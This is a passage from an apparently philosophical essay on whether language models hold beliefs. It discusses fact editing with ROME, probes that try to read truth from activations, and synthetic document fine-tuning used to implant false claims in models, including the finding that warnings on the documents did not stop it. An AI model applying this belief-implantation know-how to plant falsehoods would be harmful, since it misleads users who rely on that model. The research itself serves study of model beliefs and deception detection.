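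Goldstein's main result concerns what happens when a model acts on such answers. If it bets according to them, it buys a ticket on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for 30. Each winning ticket pays 100 dollars. If either candidate wins, the model collects 100 dollars and pays out 100. If neither wins, no ticket pays, so the model loses 40 dollars in every case.

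A similar construction applies to preferences. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. When asked to choose between two options at a time, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Majority voting can produce cycles for the same reason. A trader could charge the model a small fee for each exchange and lead it back to the option it started with, so that it loses money on every cycle.

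Goldstein describes this incoherence as guaranteed by the architecture, but the proof needs several assumptions. Under greedy selection, the most probable hypothesis must have a probability below 0.5, and the others must agree on the right questions. If hypothesis 1 had a probability of 0.51, its answer would win every time and the model's answers would be coherent. Uncertainty about preferences doesn't always produce circular preferences either. With probabilities of 0.4 for A > B > C, 0.3 for B > A > C and 0.3 for B > C > A, the model consistently ranks B first, A second and C third.

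Random drawing makes incoherence easier to produce, but Goldstein somewhat overstates how easy when he writes that a model becomes exploitable in this way as soon as it gives some probability to two different orders. If the orders are A, B, C and A, C, B, the model always picks A when A is on offer, so its three choices can't form a circle. The model may still pay to exchange B for C and later pay to change back.

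The proof also assumes that the model's probabilities for words are semantically coherent, meaning that they depend on what the sentences mean, so that "yes" to a question is as probable as "no" to its negation. Real models often violate this assumption. The violation is another kind of incoherence, so it doesn't make them rational, but Goldstein's result therefore concerns an idealised model. He considers whether a model could be made to violate the assumption so that its answers agree, by giving "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B" whenever it would answer "no" to each separately. Such a model would predict text badly, since people who accept A tend to accept "A or B".

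The assumption that models remain uncertain about answers to probability questions is more doubtful. Goldstein defends it on the grounds that human writing contains many different estimates and that training discourages extreme predictions. This is plausible for a model that only imitates text. But fine-tuning can reward one answer over the others, and nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving most of its probability to the weighted average. Under greedy selection, the model wouldn't need to be certain of that answer, since any probability above 0.5 would be enough to select it. The barrier therefore depends as much on what training rewards as on next-word prediction itself.

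Finally, the questions have to come in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model receives its earlier answers along with each new question. Once it has said that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a good enough model can work out that A or B must be 70% likely. Goldstein suggests that each conversation might then contain a separate agent, with beliefs that last only as long as the conversation. This resembles fragmentation, except that the first few answers may determine what the fragment contains. "The model believes that A is 30% likely" would then be false of the model in general but could be true of the model in that conversation.

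Goldstein's proof would be a serious problem for attributing beliefs to language models if belief required perfect coherence, though people would fail the same test. If approximate coherence is enough, the proof doesn't settle whether models have it, because how incoherent they are depends on how much the hypotheses disagree. Suppose hypothesis 1 is unchanged, but hypothesis 2 gives 29%, 39% and 68%, and hypothesis 3 gives 31%, 37% and 68%. The model then answers 30%, 40% and 68%, and loses 2 dollars instead of 40.

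Goldstein accepts that most theories of belief require only approximate coherence, but he thinks models may still fall short. When people depart from rational choice, we can describe them as mostly rational, with random errors or particular biases. His example is an organism that chooses the best action 95% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. He argues that we can better explain a model's incoherent answers by saying that it follows its word probabilities. But two explanations can both be good. Even if a neuroscientist could explain a person's every word without mentioning beliefs, we would still predict that person better by knowing what they believe. On an interpretationist view, whether the model has beliefs depends on whether attributing them also explains a great deal, including why its word probabilities are what they are.

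Whether a model is consistent enough to have beliefs depends partly on how often it contradicts itself. Goldstein proposes a benchmark to measure this and suggests that being coherent as often as people are might be enough. The benchmark should count contradictions within a conversation separately from those between conversations, because his proof gives a reason to expect only the second kind.

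## Whether a network can gain or lose one belief at a time

People often seem to gain or lose a single belief, which seems to be a problem for the view that each belief depends on many others. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They argue that this could not happen in certain neural networks, and that a mind built like those networks would have no beliefs. Researchers have since tried to change single facts in language models, and their results bear on this argument.

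### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues think common sense treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in thought and action. They call this view propositional modularity. Beliefs are functionally discrete if a believer can gain or lose them separately, and if one can influence thought or action while another does not. They are semantically interpretable if each has content we can use to predict what the believer will do.

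Inspector Clouseau's beliefs illustrate the causal part. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he used the first belief, the second, or both.

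Modularity is compatible with the richness requirement. Ramsey and colleagues say that having one belief may presuppose "a substantial network of related beliefs", and that someone who knew nothing of cars, keys or refrigerators could not come to believe what Henry believed. But with that background, a person can gain or lose a single belief while the rest stay the same. Davidson could agree, since Henry still has thousands of beliefs about keys and kitchens after his nap. Only an extreme holist, who thinks that every belief depends on every other, has to deny that the story is possible as told.

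### Two small networks

Many older models of memory are modular by design. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for "Cats have paws" without changing anything else.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that did a similar job in a different way. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a string of 16 ones and zeros. The first eight digits stood for an animal and the last eight for a property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs"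 and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights and five biases, which are adjustable numbers that the hidden and output units add to their totals. Eight of the inputs for "Dogs have fur" are ones, so 32 of the 64 weights leading from the inputs contribute to the answer. "Cats have fur" also uses 32 and shares 24 of them with "Dogs have fur". No group of weights is reserved for a single proposition. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored information about paws helped it to answer a question about fur.

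Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no part of Network B corresponded to the extra proposition. Both networks represented that dogs have fur, but they could find nothing else that the networks shared as a result. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a real psychological kind, about whom we can make general predictions, but the networks that represent this proposition did not seem to form a kind.

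They argue that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston turned out not to exist. They don't claim that memory does work this way. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes this as the most widely debated argument from connectionism (the study of such networks as models of the mind) to the conclusion that there are no beliefs.

The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks can end up with very different weights even when they learn exactly the same propositions, if their training starts from different random numbers. Henry's case concerns one mind before and after a change, so the corresponding test would be to try to change a single thing a trained network has learned.

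### Whether separate beliefs need separate places

Some critics suggested that a belief is the pattern of activation its proposition produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last much longer than activations. Other critics identified a belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern, which is close to Chalmers's view that weights encode dispositional attitudes. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last but argue that the dispositions in Network A are inseparable. If Clouseau's mind worked this way, nothing would make it true that he had relied on his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train.

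Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel answered with a counterexample, a network in which one representation is causally active while another, encoded in the same connections, is not. A much simpler case shows why sharing weights needn't prevent beliefs from being separate. Suppose a network has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and its output for an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

A network that multiplies its two inputs by weights of 4 and 2 and adds the results gives 6 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1). Both weights contribute to both answers, so the answers aren't stored in separate places. An engineer can still change one without changing the other. Setting the weights to 8 and −2 raises the second answer to 10 and leaves the first at 6.

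This works because the two input vectors are perpendicular. Network A's inputs overlap heavily, and its hidden units don't simply add their inputs, so it may not be possible to change one of its answers without changing others. Researchers therefore have to examine each network to find out whether it has functionally discrete states, and can't settle this just by observing that its storage is distributed.

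Paul Smolensky replied to the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common by arguing that connectionist theory can supply the shared properties. In the two-weight example, all pairs of weights that add up to more than 5 give a high answer to the input (1, 1). The pairs (4, 2) and (8, −2) both belong to this region, although they look quite different. Andy Clark also thought that the common property would appear at a higher level of description, for instance in how a network's activation patterns cluster. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks support his view, since networks with different numbers of units developed similar patterns of distances. However, a shared region of weights is of little interest if it means only that the networks give the same answer to one question. To be a belief in the common-sense meaning of the word, it should also help predict how the networks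 answer other questions.

A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a neural network might have a hidden code of this kind, and that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if anyone found one.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for something like it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first used a method called causal tracing to find which activations matter when a language model recalls a fact. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, it works as follows:

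1. The researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and record its activations and the probability it gives to "Paris".
2. They run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that encode the words "Eiffel Tower", so that the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation to its value from the first run, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

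Suppose the probability is 0.9 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.6. That activation has an effect of 0.5. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. They took this as evidence that the model retrieves facts about a subject there.

They then edited the weights with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats one matrix of weights, *W*, as a memory that turns a *key* into a *value*. The key *k* is the list of activations that the words "Eiffel Tower" produce just before this matrix. The researchers search for a value *v*\* that makes the model continue with "Rome", and then change the matrix so that *k* produces *v*\*. The simplest change that does this is

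*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v*\* − *Wk*), which is *v*\*. For any other key *q*, the output changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*q* / *k*ᵀ*k*. If the key for the Colosseum is perpendicular to *k*, this fraction is 0 and the output for the Colosseum stays the same. If *k* is (1, 0) and the key for Blackpool Tower is (0.6, 0.8), the output for Blackpool Tower changes by 60% as much as the output for *k*. ROME uses a refined formula that accounts for typical keys to keep these side effects small.

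After an edit of this kind, a model will also put the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt is reworded, and most of its other answers stay the same. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing in a network with distributed storage corresponds to a single fact. But the edit does much less than a change of mind would. A tourist who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would add it to her list of sights to see there. The edited model still lists the Colosseum and the Pantheon without the tower, because a prompt about Rome's famous sights contains the key for Rome but not the key for the tower, so it doesn't trigger the new value.

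In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and no longer in the same city as the Louvre, but should still give the same height for it. Across thousands of edits, the methods of the time often failed to produce the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than altering the weights.

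Peter Hase and colleagues also weakened the case for a hidden code. They compared how strongly causal tracing indicated that a layer stored a fact with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relation. Edits could succeed even in layers where causal tracing indicated that the fact was not stored. A successful edit may therefore add something that overrides the old fact later in the computation, without replacing a record of it. Such an edit shows that engineers can change one answer, but it isn't good evidence that the model had stored the original answer as a separate item in the layer they edited.

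In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues trained a language model on artificial data so that they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit. They used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose 80% of the people in the data who studied at a conservatory are musicians, but only 10% of those who studied at a law school are. If an edit changes Ana's place of study from the law school to the conservatory, the credence that she is a musician should rise from 0.1 to 0.8. The edits changed the models' credences in the target sentences, but the edited models often failed to adjust their credences in related sentences as Bayes' theorem required.

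### What a holist and an opponent would predict

The failures of these early edits don't settle whether Davidson is right or each belief stands alone. Davidson could say that the model never came to believe that the tower was in Rome, because a state without the usual consequences is not that belief. His opponent could say that the model did believe it but was bad at inference. Ramsey and colleagues themselves allow that a man, Henry, may have a long-standing belief that his keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom. But a word from his wife would probably remind Henry of the refrigerator, whereas the edited model fails even when the prompt raises the relevant subject.

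The two sides disagree more usefully about what it takes to change a belief successfully.

| | A holist who follows Davidson | An opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **What training must supply** | The new claim together with enough connections to other beliefs | The new claim, repeated often enough |
| **What happens to related answers** | They change with the new belief, or there is no new belief | They may lag behind, because inference is a separate ability |
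| **Which claims are hardest to add** | Those that conflict with the most other beliefs | Those that replace the most firmly stored item |

To test these predictions, researchers needed a method that could do more than change a single answer.

### Implanting facts with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such a method, called synthetic document fine-tuning. It starts with a false claim, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A language model writes a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. The model then uses this context to generate thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted. The researchers then train a second model to predict the text of these documents. In their main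 experiments they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B and compared the results with those of two methods that need less computation. The first was a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), for which they chose the most convincing of 20 candidates. The second was AlphaEdit, a later method based on ROME. AlphaEdit can only replace one short phrase with another, so they split each universe context into single sentences and made a separate edit for each.

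Slocum and colleagues call what they are measuring "belief depth", and they divide it into three parts.

*Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. The researchers asked the model trained on the baking claim to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. That budget depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers it found ambiguous. Prompting and document training did well on these tests, but AlphaEdit did badly. Although the documents were all in English, the trained models also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

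*Robustness* is whether the claim survives scrutiny. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second language model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes argued back. Having a reasoning model think longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect. When the model brought up both baking temperatures in its reasoning, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. Models changed sides partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

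The third part is *internal representation*. Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the corresponding truth as false. Document training did well by this measure for all but the most implausible claims. Prompting also did well, even though prompted models tended to abandon the claim after a few turns of argument. The probe could therefore classify a claim as true even when the model did not hold it firmly.

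Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 claims that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested whether the probes could tell true from false on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that date. Slocum and colleagues rightly warn that detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe relied partly on a feature for how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

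### One fact or a small world

Document training can give a model something much more like a new belief than ROME could, but it supplies more than one proposition. Slocum and colleagues included details in the universe context partly to settle questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year or something would keep it the same. For a false claim about stock market traders and the Fibonacci sequence, the documents supplied an invented researcher, a mechanism in the brain and an analysis of 14 million trades. When asked to improve a trading program, the trained model cited the researcher as well as the claim.

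They also varied the documents while keeping their number at 40,000, from a set made up entirely of paraphrases of the universe context to a set generated from many different prompts. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked the models about the claim directly, but it greatly improved results on the tests of generality. This supports the holist's prediction that repetition isn't enough, since models trained on mostly the same text could give the right answer but make little further use of it.

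An opponent can explain this without holism. Varied documents may only teach the model to retrieve the same stored claim in more situations, without adding any necessary background. Practical experience fits this explanation fairly well. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that their models often answered direct questions about an implanted fact correctly but ignored it when working on a task. For example, a document stating that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect when the model rewrote a TypeScript program. Documents that connected the rule specifically to rewriting TypeScript programs helped.

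The holist can reply that these documents also gave the model a new belief about how the rule applies to TypeScript. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the extra documents supplied both a reminder and a further belief. On either explanation, a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that the model has a belief that would guide its actions.

### Plausible and implausible claims

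Slocum and colleagues divided their claims into four classes by how strongly they expected the model to resist them.

| Class | Example of a false claim | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually succeeded, and strict probes couldn't detect it |
| Events before the end of the training data | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually succeeded, and strict probes missed three of five |
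| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly succeeded, but strict probes usually detected it |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny, and probes usually detected it |

The first class is the easiest test, because the original model had learned nothing to the contrary and already treated many of the claims as plausible. As a finer measure, the researchers recorded the probability the original model assigned to each false claim in a multiple-choice test. This gave the same overall pattern and accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of success.

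The model trained on the gravity claim would use an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This resembles fragmentation, because the type of task seems to determine which of two bodies of information the model uses.

Davidson's view predicts the difficulty with egregious claims. A model can accept that a golfer turned down an offer without changing its mind about much else, but it can't consistently accept an inverse cube law of gravity and keep what it has learned about orbits. The opponent predicts the same difficulty, because the gravity claim also contradicts the inverse square law, which appears in countless textbooks and is presumably stored very firmly.

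Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how hard it is to instill two false claims in a network. The first would contradict a very common statement from which little follows, such as by putting Bastille Day on 15 July. The second would conflict with basic science but never have been denied in any text, such as the claim that water in some obscure lake flows uphill. The lake claim should be harder to instill if the difficulty comes from conflict with other beliefs, and the holiday claim should be harder if it comes from the strength of a single stored item.

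The claim about Roman concrete is the most similar to the lake example. Few texts probably mention whether such concrete absorbs methane, but the claim conflicts with chemistry. Document training mostly succeeded in implanting claims of this kind, which suggests that a model can acquire a belief that conflicts with what it has learned if the conflict is hard to notice. This is evidence against a strict consistency requirement, but not against Davidson's and Cherniak's weaker requirements, which allow exceptions.

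### Evidence that a model ignores

An interpreter who followed Lewis would expect a model to believe what its evidence supports, but Slocum and colleagues found that their models were poor at weighing evidence. Replacing respected institutions in the documents with invented ones made no difference. They also added a notice to every document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The original model could recognise these documents as untrustworthy when asked, yet training on them still implanted the claims, except the egregious ones, for which the warning reduced belief.

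Implantation failed almost completely when the researchers instead trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt said the claim was false and told the model to pretend it was true. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. Learning to produce the same false statements as a pretence therefore had different effects from learning them as fact, which supports calling the result of ordinary document training a belief and not merely a habit of speech.

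The finding about warnings makes it harder to interpret the model as a rational believer throughout. A person who read 40,000 articles all marked as hoaxes would have no good reason to believe them. One could reply that training is more like brain surgery than reading, so the model never had the warnings as evidence. In that case, training would have caused the new belief without giving the model a reason for it, and the holist would have to judge the belief by how it fits with the model's other beliefs afterwards.

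### What else changes

Henry's nap removed only one belief, but document training is less selective. Slocum and colleagues found that trained models tended to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. When asked about careers in healthcare policy, for example, one model mentioned the drug in its implanted claim. Mixing in web pages reduced this tendency, as did placing a special tag before each synthetic document so that the model learned to associate the material with the tag. Højmark and Scheurer left out both precautions in some experiments because they wanted their models to use the information more often. They also saw some loss of general ability, and one model ended 2% to 10% of its answers in gibberish.

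Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained to believe a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for 24 real things with that for 24 fictional ones. The fictional things included Hogwarts and, in a separate test, things the researchers had made up, such as the "Ondari River".

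This is weaker evidence for holism than it looks. Implanting one claim did change the model's verdict on unrelated things, but the holist's connections are supposed to run through content, and nothing about an invented river follows from a false claim about, say, the Higgs boson. A simpler explanation is that the training documents treat many invented people and institutions as real, so a model trained on them may learn to do the same with other unfamiliar names. Another of the researchers' measurements suggests that the damage is limited. They decoded the models' activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". A model with one implanted claim produced few of these terms for that claim, but still produced them for other false claims.

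Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to make beliefs easier to add and remove. They trained one model on documents about many claims, placing the relevant claim in a tag at the start of each document. They then put a new claim in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as something it knew. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model scored so low partly because it nearly always named the prompt as the source when it went along with a claim.

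With a suitable rate of training, the model treated a claim as true when it was in the tag but not when the tag was absent. This comes closer to Henry's nap than any of the other methods, because the researchers can add or remove one claim without changing any weights. It also fits the holist's view that a thinker with a rich background of beliefs can gain or lose a single one. But one could equally say the model learned to suppose whatever the tag contains. When a user repeatedly challenged the model, it gave up its claims more often than models trained on documents about one claim, as a person might drop a supposition more readily than a belief. Sutradhar and Roger tried to strengthen its commitment by rewarding it for not mentioning the tag, but they acknowledge that this may only have taught it to leave out the source of its claims.

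## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

When Slocum and colleagues gave language models false claims, their truth probe classified some claims as true that the models abandoned after a few turns of argument. A probe's reading is therefore imperfect evidence of what a model believes. The strength of that evidence depends on the sentences and labels that researchers used to build the probe, and on what those sentences have in common besides being true or false.

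### Training on labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect that a language model represents whether sentences are true. Text that follows the claim that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to describe it as an old misconception, while text that follows the claim that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model that distinguishes true sentences from false ones can therefore predict the next words better, even if nobody trained it to be truthful.

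They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and animals, and made most of them from tables. They took the name and number from the same row for true sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took the number from another row for false ones such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the activations in one layer. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, because a probe that had only learned which cities are in which countries would be useless for chemical elements.

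Half of the test sentences were true. The probes were right 71% of the time on average for the model OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT-6.7B some labelled examples and then asked it directly which sentences were true, it was right only about 54% of the time. They concluded that a model might "know" that a sentence it has just produced is false. But OPT-6.7B may simply have been bad at answering questions of this form.

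Testing on a new topic doesn't rule out every shortcut. The sentences were short and nearly all affirmative, and most of the false ones came from swapping one entry in a table for another. A probe could do fairly well on such sentences by detecting whether two terms, such as "Hydrogen" and "1", usually go together.

### Adding the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a larger model and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on ordinary scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts. When they added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

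The probes trained without negations scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A probe that was right about 82% of the original sentences but ignored "not" would score about 18% on their negations. The actual scores lie between 18% and 82%, which suggests that the probes responded partly to the whole sentence and partly to the words other than "not".

Researchers can add more negations to the training set, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect similar problems to remain. The labels have to be uncontroversial, which excludes sentences such as "France is hexagonal" and claims about the effects of a minimum wage. Nearly all the remaining true sentences are commonly believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth.

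What a probe can extract may also differ from what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict prices very well by reversing whatever the uncle says, but the forecasts are the opposite of what the uncle thinks. Similarly, researchers adjust a probe until its output matches their labels, and the probe may produce that match by using the activations in a way that the model does not.

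### Consistency in place of labels

Labels are unavailable for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed to find a model's knowledge by looking for consistency. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, works as follows:

1. Take a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" (call this text *x*⁺) and once with the answer "No" (*x*⁻).
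2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that gives each text a number *p* between 0 and 1, and adjust it to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

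Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The researchers get a single answer by averaging 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives 0.85 for "Yes".

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Penalty for not adding up to 1 | Penalty for lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
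| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for lack of confidence is necessary because a probe could otherwise score perfectly by giving 0.5 to every statement. But the penalty also means the probe's output isn't the model's credence. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training pushes the probe's values for a statement and its negation from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

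The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading agreed better with the correct answers, so they used labels at this final step. They describe how conjunctions could, in principle, identify the right reading without labels. A conjunction is true only if both of its parts are, but if "true" and "false" were swapped, it would count as true if either part did.

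Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before each new one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. They saw the result as a first sign that the method can find what a model knows even when the model outputs something else. But they also found that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the extra text may have confused the model without misleading it.

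The method resembles the part of Davidson's radical interpretation in which the interpreter identifies a speaker's logical words by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent. Burns and colleagues hypothesized that few features of a model other than its knowledge would have the same consistent structure.

### Unrelated features with a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have this structure. Take the feature of having an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe that gives *h* to the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* to the "No" text. Its loss is

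(*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0 + 0 = 0.

This probe's output depends only on the number of letters in the question, so it outputs "Yes" with complete confidence for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats insects?", which have 14 letters each.

The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training produces them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them separated the "Banana" texts from the "Shed" texts perfectly. When the researchers instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the text explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies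 because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then gave the wrong answers about companies but did well on other subjects, although the probes differed only in the random numbers from which their training began.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the film reviews, a probe might have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. They also compared the method with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most and makes no use of consistency. The two gave similar answers, so consistency apparently contributed little to the method's results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how this can happen. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

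Levinstein and Herrmann had already tried the method on plain sentences and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and it couldn't have been below 50%, because the researchers choose the better of the two readings afterwards. In the model's last layer, the probe mainly detected the word "not". It gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, although about half of each were true.

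Stricter tests of consistency would exclude many of these features, but probably not all. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, always equals 1. A feature for "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the test for negation just as well as a feature for "true". Farquhar and colleagues add that representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text. Those beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own.

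Consistency is therefore not sufficient for belief, but the consistency requirement only says that it is necessary. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most plain matters as well as largely consistent. That further assumption would quickly rule out the number of letters in a question as a candidate for belief. It would help much less in distinguishing the model's beliefs from those of a character who is nearly always right.

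### One truth direction or two

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to using sentences labeled true or false, but they included negated sentences and several other forms. They averaged the activations for the true sentences and for the false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the "truth direction". In the larger models they tested, a direction found with one set of sentences often separated true sentences from false ones in sets on other subjects.

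They then added the truth direction to a model's activations while it processed a false sentence, which made the model more likely to label the sentence as true. Subtracting the direction while it processed a true sentence had the opposite effect. This is evidence that the model uses what the probe detects, so it partly answers the objection about the uncle. But the experiment tested only how the model labels sentences. It didn't show that a model with altered activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell tourists to go to Rome to see the tower.

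Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of why probes have difficulty with negation. They found two directions in the network's activations that are related to truth. Along the general direction, true sentences differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, the difference reverses for negated sentences. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect. The last column is the score from a probe that combines both directions because it was trained only on affirmative sentences. The score is the general value plus twice the polarity-sensitive value.

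| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Score from the affirmative-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The tower is in Rome (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| The tower is not in Rome (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| The tower is not in Paris (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

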